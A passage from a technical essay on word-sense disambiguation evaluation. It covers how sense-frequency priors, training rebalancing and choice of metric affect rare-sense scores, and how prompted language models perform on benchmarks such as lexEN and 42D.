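In the example, sense A is nine times as common as sense B. Suppose a sentence contains a clue that is four times as common with B as with A. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of A, a probability of 69%, and the system answers A. If the system treats the two senses as equally common, the same clue makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of B, and it answers B. The choice of prior matters only when the clue is less than nine times as common with B as with A, because a stronger clue leads the system to answer B under either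 prior.

Now suppose the word occurs 1,000 times, 900 with sense A and 100 with sense B, and the clue appears in 20% of the A uses and 80% of the B uses. That is 180 sentences with sense A and 80 with sense B. Under the natural prior, the system answers A even when the clue is present, and gets 900 uses right. Under equal priors, it answers B whenever the clue is present. It then gets 80 of the 100 B uses right but 180 of the A uses wrong, so its total falls to 800. Only 80 of its 260 B answers are correct.

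A researcher can make this change without retraining the system. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, studied the method for classification in general, where some classes have far fewer examples than others. It subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from the score the system gives that class. As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, the subtraction removes the prior and keeps the evidence. Multiplying the subtracted term by a factor τ controls how far the adjustment goes, as in *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024), which applies the method to video. The adjusted score for sense *s* is

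*z*<sub>*s*</sub> − τ log *P*(*s*),

where *z*<sub>*s*</sub> is the original score. The table shows the effect on the 1,000 uses.

| τ | Prior odds, A to B | A uses right | B uses right | All uses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 0% | 100% | 10% |

At τ = 2, the system always answers B. Its rare-sense score has risen from 0% to 100%, although it has the same information about every sentence as before.

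Setting τ = 1 may still be the best choice for some purposes, even though it doesn't make the system any better at telling the senses apart. Menon and colleagues showed that their adjustment is the right one for minimising the average of the per-class error rates. The setting might also suit lexicographers looking for unusual uses.

### Experiments that rebalanced the senses

Training on SemCor gives a system a prior as well as evidence, because SemCor contains far more examples of some senses than of others. To even this out in BEM, their gloss-based system, Blevins and Zettlemoyer weighted each training example by the inverse frequency of its sense, so that every sense of a word contributed equally. BEM's score on the LFS items rose from 52.6 to 57.0, but its score on the MFS items fell from 94.1 to 89.5, and its total on ALL fell from 79.0 to 77.6. Su and colleagues count 2,650 LFS items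 and 4,603 MFS items, so BEM got about 117 more LFS items right and about 212 fewer MFS items right.

The score on senses that never occur in SemCor also rose, from 68.9 to 71.8. Reweighting gives BEM no direct information about a sense with no training examples, so the gain most likely came from a weaker bias toward the frequent senses in its training data.

Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with three training runs and found a similar trade-off. The average LFS score rose from 51.7 to 55.4, but the MFS score fell from 93.4 to 89.5 and the total fell from 78.1 to 77.1. They also tried sampling every word equally often, which lowered the LFS score to 46.4 and the MFS score to 84.9. They attributed this to too little training on the most frequent words.

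Changing the mix of training examples can have a similar effect. In *More is not always better*, Postma, Izquierdo Bevia and Vossen (2016) trained the classifier IMS on several combinations of data. They added sense-labelled WordNet glosses and automatically labelled Wikipedia sentences to SemCor, and then tested the resulting classifiers on SemEval-2013, which has 1,035 MFS items and 609 LFS items.

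| Training data | MFS items | LFS items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor | 95.6 | 14.8 | 65.6 |
| SemCor and all the Wikipedia examples | 92.8 | 29.4 | 69.3 |
| SemCor and only the LFS examples from both sources | 70.5 | 47.6 | 62.0 |
| Examples from all three, matched to the test set's sense frequencies | 96.5 | 70.3 | 86.8 |

Adding only LFS examples more than tripled the score on LFS items, a gain of about 200 items, but lost about 260 MFS items. Adding all the Wikipedia examples did better overall, gaining about 89 items and losing 29. Postma and colleagues suspected this was because the Wikipedia text was closer to the test articles in date and style. If so, these examples improved the evidence as well as weakening the prior.

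Both parts improved in the last row, but the researchers had chosen training examples to match each word's sense frequencies in the test labels. If the test set never used a sense, they kept one example of it. About 59% of the words had only one sense in the test set, so nearly all the training examples for those words had the correct answer. When the researchers kept five examples of each unused sense instead of one, the total fell from 86.8 to 82.0. They presented the result as an upper limit and acknowledged that the prior was partly responsible. An improvement in both parts is therefore convincing evidence of better disambiguation only if the prior does not come from the test answers.

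### Training on generated examples

Maru and colleagues flattened the distribution in another way. They used EXMAKER, a program that writes an example sentence for a given sense, to make one example per sense. They then trained ESCHER, the strongest of their seven systems, both on these sentences alone and with SemCor added.

| Test set | SemCor only | Generated examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
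| ALL_NEW | 81.6 | 60.8 | 80.0 |
| softEN | 86.8 | 64.3 | 84.6 |
| 42D | 54.1 | 60.3 | 60.5 |
| hardEN | 0.0 | 33.6 | 14.5 |

Trained on only the generated examples, ESCHER got 160 of the 476 hardEN items right but lost about 1,300 of the 5,766 softEN items. With SemCor added, it gained 69 items on hardEN and lost about 127 on softEN. The hardEN gains are weak evidence of better disambiguation because the original ESCHER's errors helped determine which items are in that set.

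The results on 42D, whose items have senses that don't occur in SemCor, are more encouraging. The generated examples raised ESCHER's score there by about six points. Adding SemCor to the training data preserved that gain and recovered 19 of the 21 points lost on ALL_NEW. ESCHER had probably learned something about the rare senses themselves, since a weaker preference for common senses would not explain why the gain survived the return of SemCor's uneven sense distribution. Still, the gain on 42D is only about 24 items, and ESCHER got about 79 fewer items right on ALL_NEW after the combined training.

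Maru and colleagues concluded that flattening the distribution of senses is not enough to solve hard items while preserving performance on easier ones. But the version with only generated examples doesn't isolate the effect of flattening, because it also replaced human-written sentences with program-written ones. That change may account for some of the loss.

The overall score can also rise while the rare-sense score falls. When the researchers combined all seven systems in a vote weighted by accuracy, the combination scored 82.3 on ALL_NEW, slightly above ESCHER's 81.6, but 48.9 on 42D, more than five points below ESCHER. The systems all chose the first sense too often, so a majority could outvote one that had correctly chosen a rare sense.

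### Gains without a matching loss

Some changes to BEM and its training lower the score on the MFS items much less than rebalancing does. The table compares them with the rebalanced version. Each cell gives the score before and after the change.

| Change | MFS items | LFS items | ALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sense weighted equally in training | 94.1 → 89.5 | 52.6 → 57.0 | 79.0 → 77.6 |
| Frozen BERT replaced by BEM | 94.9 → 94.1 | 37.0 → 52.6 | 73.7 → 79.0 |
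| Z-reweighting | 93.4 → 92.9 | 51.7 → 53.8 | 78.1 → 78.6 |
| Training on FEWS before SemCor | 94.1 → 93.7 | 52.6 → 52.9 | 79.0 → 78.8 |
| Training on FEWS instead of SemCor | 94.1 → 72.6 | 52.6 → 55.5 | 79.0 → 66.4 |

The clearest case of better disambiguation is the move from frozen BERT, which ignores glosses, to BEM. BEM gets about 413 more LFS items right (15.6 points) and about 37 fewer MFS items (0.8 points). Rebalancing BEM lowered its MFS score by about one point for each point it added to its LFS score. At anything like that rate, an LFS gain that large would have come with a much larger MFS loss, so most of BEM's advantage has to come from better evidence.

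Z-reweighting, which Su and colleagues proposed, has a smaller effect. It weights words rather than senses. The researchers ranked SemCor's words by frequency, divided them into groups of 300, and fitted a curve to the average number of senses per word in each group. Frequent words tend to have more senses, so the curve falls as words become rarer. Each word's weight comes from the height of the curve at its rank, squared to increase the differences. Weights range from 1 for the most frequent words to 0.1 for the rarest.

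All the examples of a word get the same weight, so the method doesn't change the balance between the word's senses in the training data. This may be why it avoids most of the usual loss. It gained about 56 LFS items and lost about 23 MFS items, and the score on senses absent from SemCor rose from 67.2 to 70.8. The LFS score rose by 3.4 points for the 300 most frequent words but fell by 3.7 for the next 300. The overall gain of half a point is small but fairly stable. All ten combinations of settings the researchers tried scored between 78.4 and 78.8, compared with an average of 78.1 for ordinary BEM.

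The results for FEWS, the set of dictionary quotations, depend on how researchers use it. Blevins and colleagues trained BEM on FEWS first and then on SemCor. The MFS and LFS scores barely changed, but the score on senses absent from SemCor rose from 68.9 to 74.8, or about 67 more correct answers out of 1,139. Total correct answers fell by about 15, so BEM must have lost around 80 on senses that do occur in SemCor. The MFS and LFS scores don't show this trade-off because both groups include senses absent from SemCor. The researchers also note that BEM may have seen closely related senses in FEWS, under different definitions.

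The 0.3-point gain on LFS items is too small to mean much. When Su and colleagues trained ordinary BEM three times with its published code, its average LFS score was 0.9 points below the published score.

When Blevins and colleagues trained BEM only on FEWS, it scored higher on LFS items than ordinary BEM, and its score on senses absent from SemCor reached 80.5. But it got about 990 fewer MFS items right, and its overall score was only 1.2 points higher than always choosing WordNet's first sense would give. A leaderboard that ranked systems by LFS score alone would place this version above ordinary BEM.

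Even this version scored 17.1 points higher on MFS items than on LFS items. Blevins and colleagues suggested that BERT had already learned from ordinary text how often each sense occurs. That may partly explain the gap, but the MFS items include 1,301 words with only one listed sense, which BEM can't get wrong. Without them, its MFS score would be about 62 and the gap about six points.

### Better labels or a better prior?

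The largest recent gain came from correcting the training labels. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor, and its labels differed from the originals for 21.3% of the examples. They retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC on the new labels and changed nothing else. On two human-labelled test sets, the three systems gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on items whose answer is not WordNet's first sense and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others. BEM's total score on ALL rose from 77.7 to 81.1, and its score on 42D rose by 23 points. Relabelling with a second model, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results.

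Relabelling also changed the prior, reducing the share of labels that were WordNet's first sense from 73.7% to 68.1%. Part of the gain on rare senses may therefore have come at the expense of accuracy on common ones. This can't explain all of the gain, because rebalancing lowered BEM's total score, while relabelling raised it by more than three points. Philippov and colleagues argue that the original annotators chose the first sense too readily, and that the systems learned this error from them.

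A more accurate prior could also have contributed. The first sense is an accepted answer for 65.2% of the items in ALL, which is closer to the new share than to the old one. Unlike the matched training data in the 2016 experiment, the new labels did not come from the test answers. A system that learns more realistic sense frequencies from such labels should also do better on other text with similar frequencies, even if it uses the context of each sentence no better than before.

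### What to report with a rare-sense score

A rare-sense score should be reported with the same system's accuracy on common senses. Both figures should come from the same trained model with the same settings, since a researcher could otherwise report the rare-sense score of a rebalanced version and the overall score of the ordinary one. For sets that contain no common senses, such as 42D, the common-sense figure has to come from another test, such as ALL_NEW. The report should also give the number of items behind each figure, because a point can represent more items in one than in the other.

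It also helps to know what percentage of the system's rare-sense answers are correct. In the example with 1,000 uses, the system found 80% of the rare uses under equal priors, but only 31% of its rare-sense answers were correct. Researchers can calculate this second percentage only from a test that includes common uses.

When a new system gains on rare senses and loses on common ones, the two scores may not show whether it disambiguates better. For a stricter comparison, researchers could adjust the old system's prior by changing τ until both systems had the same accuracy on common senses. They would have to choose τ on separate development data and assume some small frequency for senses with no training examples, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the new system still found more of the rare uses, a simple change of prior could not explain its advantage.

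## Which summary statistics account for the skew?

Splitting a test set by sense frequency gives two scores, but leaderboards rank systems by a single score. Some standard statistics give rare senses more weight than accuracy does, and others subtract what a system could score without using the context. These statistics can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Five statistics on one word

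Suppose a word has two senses, X and Y, and 90 of its 100 test items have sense X. For each sense *i*, let *t*<sub>*i*</sub> be the number of items with that gold label, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> the number of times the system chooses it, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> the number of times that choice is right. Recall for the sense is *c*<sub>*i*</sub>/*t*<sub>*i*</sub>, and precision is *c*<sub>*i*</sub>/*g*<sub>*i*</sub>. *N* is the number of items, *k* is the number of senses, and *b* is the accuracy of the MFS baseline, here 90%.

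The table applies five statistics to three ways of answering. The first two ways of answering ignore the sentence. The third, like the system with equal priors in the earlier example, uses a clue in the sentence and correctly labels 80% of the uses of each sense.

| Statistic | Formula | Always X | Always Y | Follows the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*A*) | Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> / *N* | 90% | 10% | 80% |
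| Mean recall per sense | (1/*k*) Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub>/*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | (1/*k*) Σ 2*c*<sub>*i*</sub>/(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> + *t*<sub>*i*</sub>) | 47% | 9% | 66% |
| Cohen's kappa | (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*) | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Gain over baseline | (*A* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) | 0 | −8 | −1 |

Mean recall is the chance that the system is right on a random use of a randomly chosen sense. For a word with *k* senses, any rule that ignores the sentence scores 1/*k*, because its recalls on the senses add up to 1. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) also shows that mean recall stays the same when only the proportions of the classes change. If half of the word's uses had sense Y, the system that follows the clue would still score 80%.

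Mean recall is stable in this way, but it doesn't measure how often a given answer is wrong. In the last column, fewer than a third of the Y answers are right. An average can also hide large differences between classes. A 2017 contest on classifying the sentiment of tweets used mean recall to choose the winner, and one of the two joint winners had recalls from 51% to 88% across the three classes. Opitz points out that the fifth-place system had higher accuracy and recalls between 64% and 70%.

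Macro-F1 penalises wrong answers. The rule that always answers X has 90% precision and 100% recall on sense X, for an F1 of 94.7%. Its F1 on sense Y is zero, so its macro-F1 is 47.4%. But macro-F1 also depends on the split between senses. The system that follows the clue scores 66% here and would score 80% on an even split, even though it tells the senses apart equally well in both cases.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) distinguishes two formulas that are both called macro F1. The first, used in the table, averages the F1 scores. The second, given in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), calculates F1 from the average precision and average recall. Both give 47% for the rule that always answers X, but the second gives 71% for the system that follows the clue, five points more than the first. Opitz and Burst proved that the gap can reach 50 points and that the two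 formulas can rank systems differently. They recommend the first because the second scores systems too highly when most of their errors are in one direction.

Kappa compares accuracy with *E*, the agreement expected if the system gave the same mix of answers at random. *E* is the sum of *t*<sub>*i*</sub>*g*<sub>*i*</sub>/*N*<sup>2</sup> over the senses. A rule that always answers X has an *E* of 90%, the same as its accuracy, so its kappa is zero. Because *E* depends on the system's own answers, two systems with the same accuracy can have different kappas. Opitz also shows that an extra error can raise kappa, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

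Gain over baseline is the net share of the baseline's errors that a system removes. Its formula is the same as the one derived earlier for minimum accuracy on LFS items. Philippov and colleagues measured a baseline of 61.6% on lexEN. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 95.6% is therefore a gain of 0.89, and BEM's 79.7% is a gain of 0.47. Phi 4 Mini, a small language model, scored 64.0%, a gain of only 0.06.

Gain and a system's lead in points can move in opposite directions. Merging similar senses in lexEN shrank BEM's lead but raised its gain from 0.47 to 0.62, because the baseline left fewer errors to remove. Gain becomes unstable when the baseline is almost always right. In Loureiro and colleagues' test for *pitcher*, only 13 of 2,819 items use the container sense, so one item changes the gain by almost 0.08.

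### The same accuracy, with opposite errors

Loureiro and colleagues' test for *pound* is close to the 90/10 example, with 87 uses of the unit of mass and ten of the currency. Their nearest-neighbour method, using the larger version of BERT, was right 89.7% of the time, the same as the MFS baseline. The baseline got all ten uses of the currency wrong, while the nearest-neighbour method got them all right but mislabelled ten uses of the unit of mass as the currency.

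The baseline and the nearest-neighbour method have the same accuracy, so the method's gain over baseline is zero. Mean recall is 50% for the baseline and 94.3% for the method, macro-F1 is 47.3% and 80.3%, and kappa is 0 and 0.61. These differences show that the method was using the sentence, even though it got no more labels right than the baseline.

The published comparison seems to mix macro-F1 with mean recall. Loureiro and colleagues list the nearest-neighbour method's macro-F1 on *pound* as 94.3, but a system with ten errors on these items cannot have a macro-F1 above 80.3. The listed figure is the method's mean recall, as are its figures for *deck* and *yard*, while the figures for the baseline and fine-tuned BERT are consistent with macro-F1.

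This matters because the better method in the study depended on the metric. Across the 20 nouns, fine-tuning had the higher average accuracy (97.5% against 95.8%), but the nearest-neighbour method had the higher average macro-F1 (96.4 against 95.1). Recalculating the macro-F1 scores for only *pound*, *deck* and *yard* lowers the nearest-neighbour average to about 94.4, so the reversal would probably disappear if both methods were scored with the same formula.

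### Macro-F1 on a whole test set

Maru and colleagues argue that researchers should report macro-F1, calculated over all the senses in a test set, alongside the usual micro-F1, because micro-F1 can hide mediocre results on rare senses. On ALL_NEW, ESCHER falls from 81.6 in micro-F1 to 78.7 in macro-F1. SyntagRank, which chose the first sense most often of the seven systems, falls furthest, from 68.5 to 61.4.

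In one of their experiments, all seven systems voted with equal weight, and the combination had a micro-F1 of 81.6 on ALL_NEW, the same as ESCHER alone. Its macro-F1 was 77.8, nearly a point below ESCHER's. On 42D, the set of rare senses from 42 subjects, its micro-F1 was more than seven points below ESCHER's. In this case macro-F1 correctly ranked ESCHER higher, which micro-F1 on ALL_NEW did not, but it greatly understated the difference.

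Macro-F1 does not change the ranking of the seven systems on ALL or ALL_NEW, apart from a tie between BEM and EWISER. Splitting the results by frequency is more informative, because Generationary ranks ahead of GlossBERT on the LFS items.

The correction is weak because most words in these test sets occur in only one sense. Raganato and colleagues count 1,093 different words and 1,335 different senses in Senseval-2, so at least about 850 of the words appear in a single sense. If that sense is the word's first, the MFS baseline gets an F1 of 100% on the word. The baseline's score therefore drops much less on a whole test set than on a word whose senses all appear in the test.

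Kappa has a similar problem if every sense in ALL counts as a separate class. Each sense makes up such a small share of the items that chance agreement is close to zero, so the MFS baseline would have a kappa of about 0.65, almost the same as its accuracy. For the baseline to score zero, as it does in the 90/10 example, researchers would have to calculate kappa separately for each word, and most words have too few items for that. Gain over baseline avoids this because it needs only two totals.

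Averages over senses are also noisy. The five sets in ALL have, on average, between 1.2 and 2.0 items for each sense that occurs in them. Recall for a sense with one item can only be 0% or 100%, and that item affects the average over senses as much as all the items of a sense that occurs 20 times. Loureiro and colleagues reported accuracy but no macro-F1 for their human annotators, who labelled 50 items per word, because a sample that small may contain no example of a rare sense.

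On 42D, all seven systems have a higher macro-F1 than micro-F1. ESCHER has a macro-F1 of 58.9 and a micro-F1 of 54.1, and BEM has 53.2 and 47.8. Because 42D leaves out first senses, the senses that occur most often in the test are not the most common ones in English. A passage may use a word several times in the same rare sense, and a system that gets that sense wrong loses every one of those items in micro-F1 but only one sense in macro-F1. This repetition probably explains why macro-F1 is higher here. Macro-F1 reduces the weight of senses that are frequent in the test set, which need not be the senses that a system has come to favor through training.

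The gap between macro-F1 and micro-F1 can shrink while both scores fall, so a small gap is not in itself a good sign. When ESCHER was trained only on one generated sentence per sense, it scored 61.0 in macro-F1 and 60.8 in micro-F1 on ALL_NEW, both far lower than before.

### Pooling small subsets

Researchers usually merge the LFS items from several test sets because each set has few. The counts for the five sets below come from their first-sense baselines, and the last column gives the 95% margin of error for a system that gets about half the items right.

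| Test set | LFS items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | about 758 | ±3.6 points |
| Senseval-3 | about 625 | ±3.9 points |
| SemEval-2007 | about 204 | ±6.9 points |
| SemEval-2013 | about 608 | ±4.0 points |
| SemEval-2015 | about 329 | ±5.4 points |
| ALL | 2,525 | ±2.0 points |
| 42D | 370 | ±5.1 points |

A pooled score counts every item equally, while an average of the sets' scores counts every set equally, whatever its size. If a system gets 5 of 20 items right in one set (25%) and 108 of 180 in another (60%), its pooled score is 113/200, or 56.5%, but its average score is 42.5%. The average is 14 points lower because it gives the smaller set half the weight instead of a tenth.

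The average also has a larger margin of error here, about ten points versus seven for the pooled score, because half of it depends on 20 items. It can still be the better choice if the sets represent subjects that matter equally, because a pooled score mostly reflects whichever subject supplied the most items.

The difference is smaller on the standard benchmark. Pooling the five sets gives 65.2 for WordNet's first sense and 79.0 for BEM, while averaging the sets' scores gives 63.8 and 78.5. BEM's lead over the baseline is therefore 13.8 points with pooling and 14.7 with averaging. SemEval-2007 causes most of this difference because it contains only 6% of the items but counts for a fifth of the average.

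Verbs are 23% of ALL but about 33% of its LFS items, because WordNet's first sense is wrong for half of the verbs. Verbs therefore count for more in a pooled LFS score than in the score on ALL. Only about 66 of the LFS items are adverbs, too few to measure accuracy on them to within ten points.

### When a difference is larger than chance

The margins in the table come from the formula 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), where *a* is the system's accuracy and *n* the number of items. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Philippov and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They draw many new test sets of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats, and measure how much the score varies. For GPT-5.5 on all 4,861 items of lexEN, the bootstrap gives a range of 95.0% to 96.2%.

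Comparing two systems' separate ranges is a poor way to decide which is better, because both systems answered the same items. A paired test uses only the items where one system is right and the other is wrong, since items that both get right or both get wrong don't help distinguish the systems.

For example, ESCHER got 200 of the 370 items in 42D right, and Generationary got 181. That lead of 19 is too large to attribute to chance only if there were fewer than about 94 items that exactly one of the two systems got right. Researchers can't calculate that count from the published scores alone, but they can from the systems' answers, which Maru and colleagues released.

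Philippov and colleagues found no clear difference among their top three language models in a paired comparison on all of lexEN. They also compared the models on the 307 items that lexicographers had reviewed and kept. They estimated that a comparison on that few items could miss a real gap of up to about seven points, so the lack of a clear winner on this subset is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

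These calculations assume that the items are independent, but items from the same passage often are not. A word nearly always keeps one sense throughout a text, so a system that gets it wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reports that allowing for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error.

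The effect is probably smaller on 42D, which has only about nine items per passage. If the correlation between results in the same passage were 0.1, the margin of error would grow from about five points to almost seven. The true correlation could be higher or lower.

### What should a headline score represent?

Researchers often choose a statistic without giving a reason. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent SemEval contests and found that about 11% gave a sensible argument for their metric. Nearly three quarters gave no argument or said only that the metric was standard. The choice reflects a disagreement about what a disambiguation test is for.

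One view is that a test should resemble the text on which people will use the system. Most uses of a word in that text have one of its common senses, so most test items should too. On this view, a system can legitimately treat sense frequency as evidence. People also assume the usual meaning when they read an unclear sentence, and a system that ignored sense frequencies would make more mistakes. Blevins and Zettlemoyer call the bias toward common senses "sometimes helpful" and suggest that future work should improve the training signal for rare senses while still taking this bias into account. Philippov and colleagues list the candidate senses in order of frequency in their standard prompt and defend this as "a mild, honest help".

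The opposing view is that a disambiguation test should measure disambiguation, and the MFS baseline gets almost two thirds of ALL right without doing any. Maru and colleagues point out that high-scoring systems still make mistakes that no human reader would. A frequency prior is also easy to obtain from a dictionary or a corpus, so a score that includes it is a poor measure of what a better model adds.

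The first view is right about what a user needs, but a standard benchmark does not necessarily provide it. The first sense is correct more often in some of ALL's five sets than in others, and much less often for the nouns that Koeling and colleagues studied in sports and finance stories. No single mix of senses can therefore represent all of these texts.

An average that gives every sense equal weight depends partly on how the dictionary's editors divide meanings. If they split one rare meaning into three senses, that meaning gets three times the weight, even though the language has not changed. Also, few people need a system for text in which all of a word's meanings are equally common.

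Opitz suggests comparing the class proportions in the test data with those expected in use, and giving more weight to class averages when the expected proportions are uncertain. He also recommends reporting more than one metric, such as accuracy and mean recall. For WSD, separate accuracies on MFS and LFS items are even more useful, because a reader can combine them in any proportion.

### Reweighting for a user's own text

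Let *q* be the share of items in a user's text that have the most frequent sense. The expected accuracy on that text is then *q* × *a*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *a*<sub>L</sub>. This is the accuracy identity with the user's share in place of the benchmark's. For ordinary BEM, *a*<sub>M</sub> is 94.1 and *a*<sub>L</sub> is 52.6. For the rebalanced version, *a*<sub>M</sub> is 89.5 and *a*<sub>L</sub> is 57.0.

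| Share of MFS items | Ordinary BEM | Rebalanced BEM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| 48.9% | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 65% | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| 80% | 85.8 | 83.0 |

The rebalanced version loses 4.6 points on MFS items and gains 4.4 on LFS items, so it scores higher overall only when the most frequent sense is correct for less than about 49% of items (4.4/(4.6 + 4.4)). In ALL, that share is well above 49%, so ordinary BEM has the higher total.

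That threshold applies to text with the same proportion of single-sense words as ALL. Both versions get those words right, so the rebalanced version loses only on MFS items with ambiguous words, by about 6.4 points. The threshold for ambiguous words alone is therefore about 41%, and Koeling and colleagues' nouns were below it in both domains.

The same calculation can allow for some errors being worse than others. On ALL, the rebalanced version adds about 1.8 errors on MFS items for each error it removes on LFS items. It is still the better choice for a user who considers an error on a rare sense more than 1.8 times as bad as one on a common sense.

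Reweighting assumes that a system is as accurate on each group in the new text as it was in the benchmark. Opitz makes the same assumption when he uses recall to predict results under new class proportions, and he warns that it ignores changes of domain. A sports story, for example, may contain unfamiliar contexts as well as a different mix of senses. The mix within the LFS group may also differ from that in ALL, with more uses of a word's second sense, say, or of its tenth.

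A user can estimate *q* by labelling a random sample. With 400 items, the estimate is accurate to within about five points. The same sample would also measure both versions' accuracy directly, so the user wouldn't have to assume that the benchmark results carry over. But 400 items would be too few to detect the difference of only one or two points between the versions over much of the range in the table.

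## Do large language models still fall back on the commonest sense?

A prompted language model chooses from a numbered list of definitions. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, by Domenico Meconi and colleagues, the model replies with the text of one definition, and a program matches the reply to a definition on the list by counting the words they share. In other tests, the model replies with the definition's number.

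If the list keeps WordNet's order, a model that always chooses option 1 matches the MFS baseline, even without any information about how common each sense is. Shuffling the list removes this clue but leaves any preference for common senses that the model acquired from its training text.

### GPT-4o and the specialised systems

Meconi and colleagues tested 16 models. They first tried 20 prompt wordings on SemEval-2007 and kept the one with the highest average score. The best and worst wordings were about five points apart, more than the gap between many systems in this field.

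GPT-4o needed three worked examples in the prompt to match ConSeC, the best specialised system in the comparison, on ALL_NEW (83.2 against 83.0). On hardEN, GPT-4o scored 45.6 without examples, while ConSeC scored 7.4. ConSeC did better on the 4,582 ALL_NEW items outside hardEN, scoring 88.5 against GPT-4o's 85.0, a lead of about 160 items.

42D is a fairer comparison because its items were not chosen based on the errors of earlier systems. It also tests more directly whether models fall back on the most common sense, because WordNet's first sense is not the answer to any of its 370 items. GPT-4o scored 76.8 on 42D, and ConSeC scored 56.6. ConSeC's score seems to be a macro-F1, like the 58.9 listed for ESCHER, because no whole number of correct answers out of 370 gives 56.6%. GPT-4o's score matches an accuracy of 284 correct answers out of 370, which is almost 23 points above ESCHER's accuracy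 and close to the rate at which two linguists agreed.

GPT-4o was still well behind an expert on ordinary items, scoring 82.5 on 400 random items where the expert scored 91.25. A second expert judged 25 of GPT-4o's 70 errors to be serious, compared with two of the first expert's 35. Not all of GPT-4o's errors came from falling back on the most common sense. For example, it took *started* in "started to cross the street" to mean a sudden jump, when the right answer was beginning an action, the sense WordNet lists first.

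### lexEN and the 2026 leaderboard

Philippov and colleagues built lexEN because they suspected that the labels in ALL_NEW had become less reliable than the best models. Three lexicographers rechecked the 363 items where GPT-5.5's answer differed from the label. They worked separately, without seeing the old label or knowing which sense a model had chosen. However, the review tool highlighted senses that earlier annotators or automatic systems had marked as plausible, which may have influenced the lexicographers. The other 4,554 items kept their old labels without review.

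The same researchers run SenseBench, a public leaderboard of language models. Its main prompt gives the target sentence with five sentences before it and one after, and lists the senses by frequency, with definitions, synonyms and examples. The table shows some of the results. For the last column, the inequality derived earlier is used to calculate, from each system's total score, the lowest accuracy it can have on LFS items (those where the first-sense rule fails).

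| Model | Score on lexEN | Minimum on LFS items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 88.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% | 82.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 77.2% | 40.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 70.2% | 22.4% |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0% | 6.3% |
| First-sense rule | 61.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | no information |

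Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked 297 items, which Claude Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5 scored 95.3% on the items it answered.

The models' accuracies on less frequent senses are probably higher than these minimums. The older specialised systems got 30% to 55% of such items right on ALL, though its labels are less accurate. Philippov and colleagues report accuracy by sense frequency only for the specialised systems they retrained, but they have released the language models' individual answers, so other researchers could calculate the same split for those models. Their main results come from runs in June and July 2026 and don't cover models released since.

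### Shuffling the list

To test whether the models were using the order of the list, Philippov and colleagues reran five of the leading configurations with the senses in a fixed random order and the rest of the prompt unchanged. The order changed for 87.6% of the items, and the accuracy of always choosing the first option fell from 61.6% to 25.2%.

| Model | Same sense chosen both times | Frequency order | Random order | Change in points |
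|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.9% | 95.25% | 95.15% | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 94.92% | 94.53% | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 94.57% | 93.81% | −0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 94.16% | 94.20% | +0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.1% | 93.38% | 93.44% | +0.06 |

The average loss was 0.23 points. Only Claude Opus 4.8's loss was clearly larger than chance, with a 95% range of 0.23 to 1.30 points. When the sense a model had chosen moved to another number in the list, the model chose it again 94% to 96% of the time.

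The position can have contributed only a little. If a model picks the first option for a share *f* of the items, regardless of its content, and answers the rest the same way in either order, shuffling would lower its score by *f* × (61.6 − 25.2), or 36.4*f* points. A loss of 0.23 points corresponds to an *f* of about 0.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8's loss to about 2%. This assumes that the items answered by position are typical. The share could be somewhat larger if models guess mainly on hard items, where the first sense is less often right.

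The test can't detect a frequency preference that the model learned in training. A model that had memorised the most frequent sense of every word and always chose it would give the same answers and score 61.6% in both orders, so it would pass. The shuffled prompt also still showed each sense's WordNet key, a code that a model familiar with WordNet might associate with the sense's usual rank.

GPT-5.5 scored 95.15% overall with the senses shuffled, so their order could not help it. Even if all its errors were on LFS items, it got 87.4% of those items right, which limits how strongly it can prefer the most frequent sense.

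When the senses were listed from most to least frequent, the five model configurations chose the first option for about 58% of the items, and it was an accepted answer for 61.6%. The seven older systems that Maru and colleagues tested chose the most frequent sense for 69% to 81% of the items in ALL, where it was accepted for 65.2%. So the leading language models don't seem to choose the most frequent sense too often overall. Some items accept two senses, which may explain why the models' figure is below 61.6%. A model could also favour the most frequent sense too much for some words and too little for others, and the average would not show this.

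I think these results make a large general bias towards the first sense very unlikely in the leading models. They could easily still have a weaker preference for it that decides only the unclear cases, and this would often help them choose the right sense.

### How much depends on the corrected labels

The minimum of 88.5% depends heavily on lexEN's corrections. Philippov and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.5 answers to 4,861 items against three versions of the labels.

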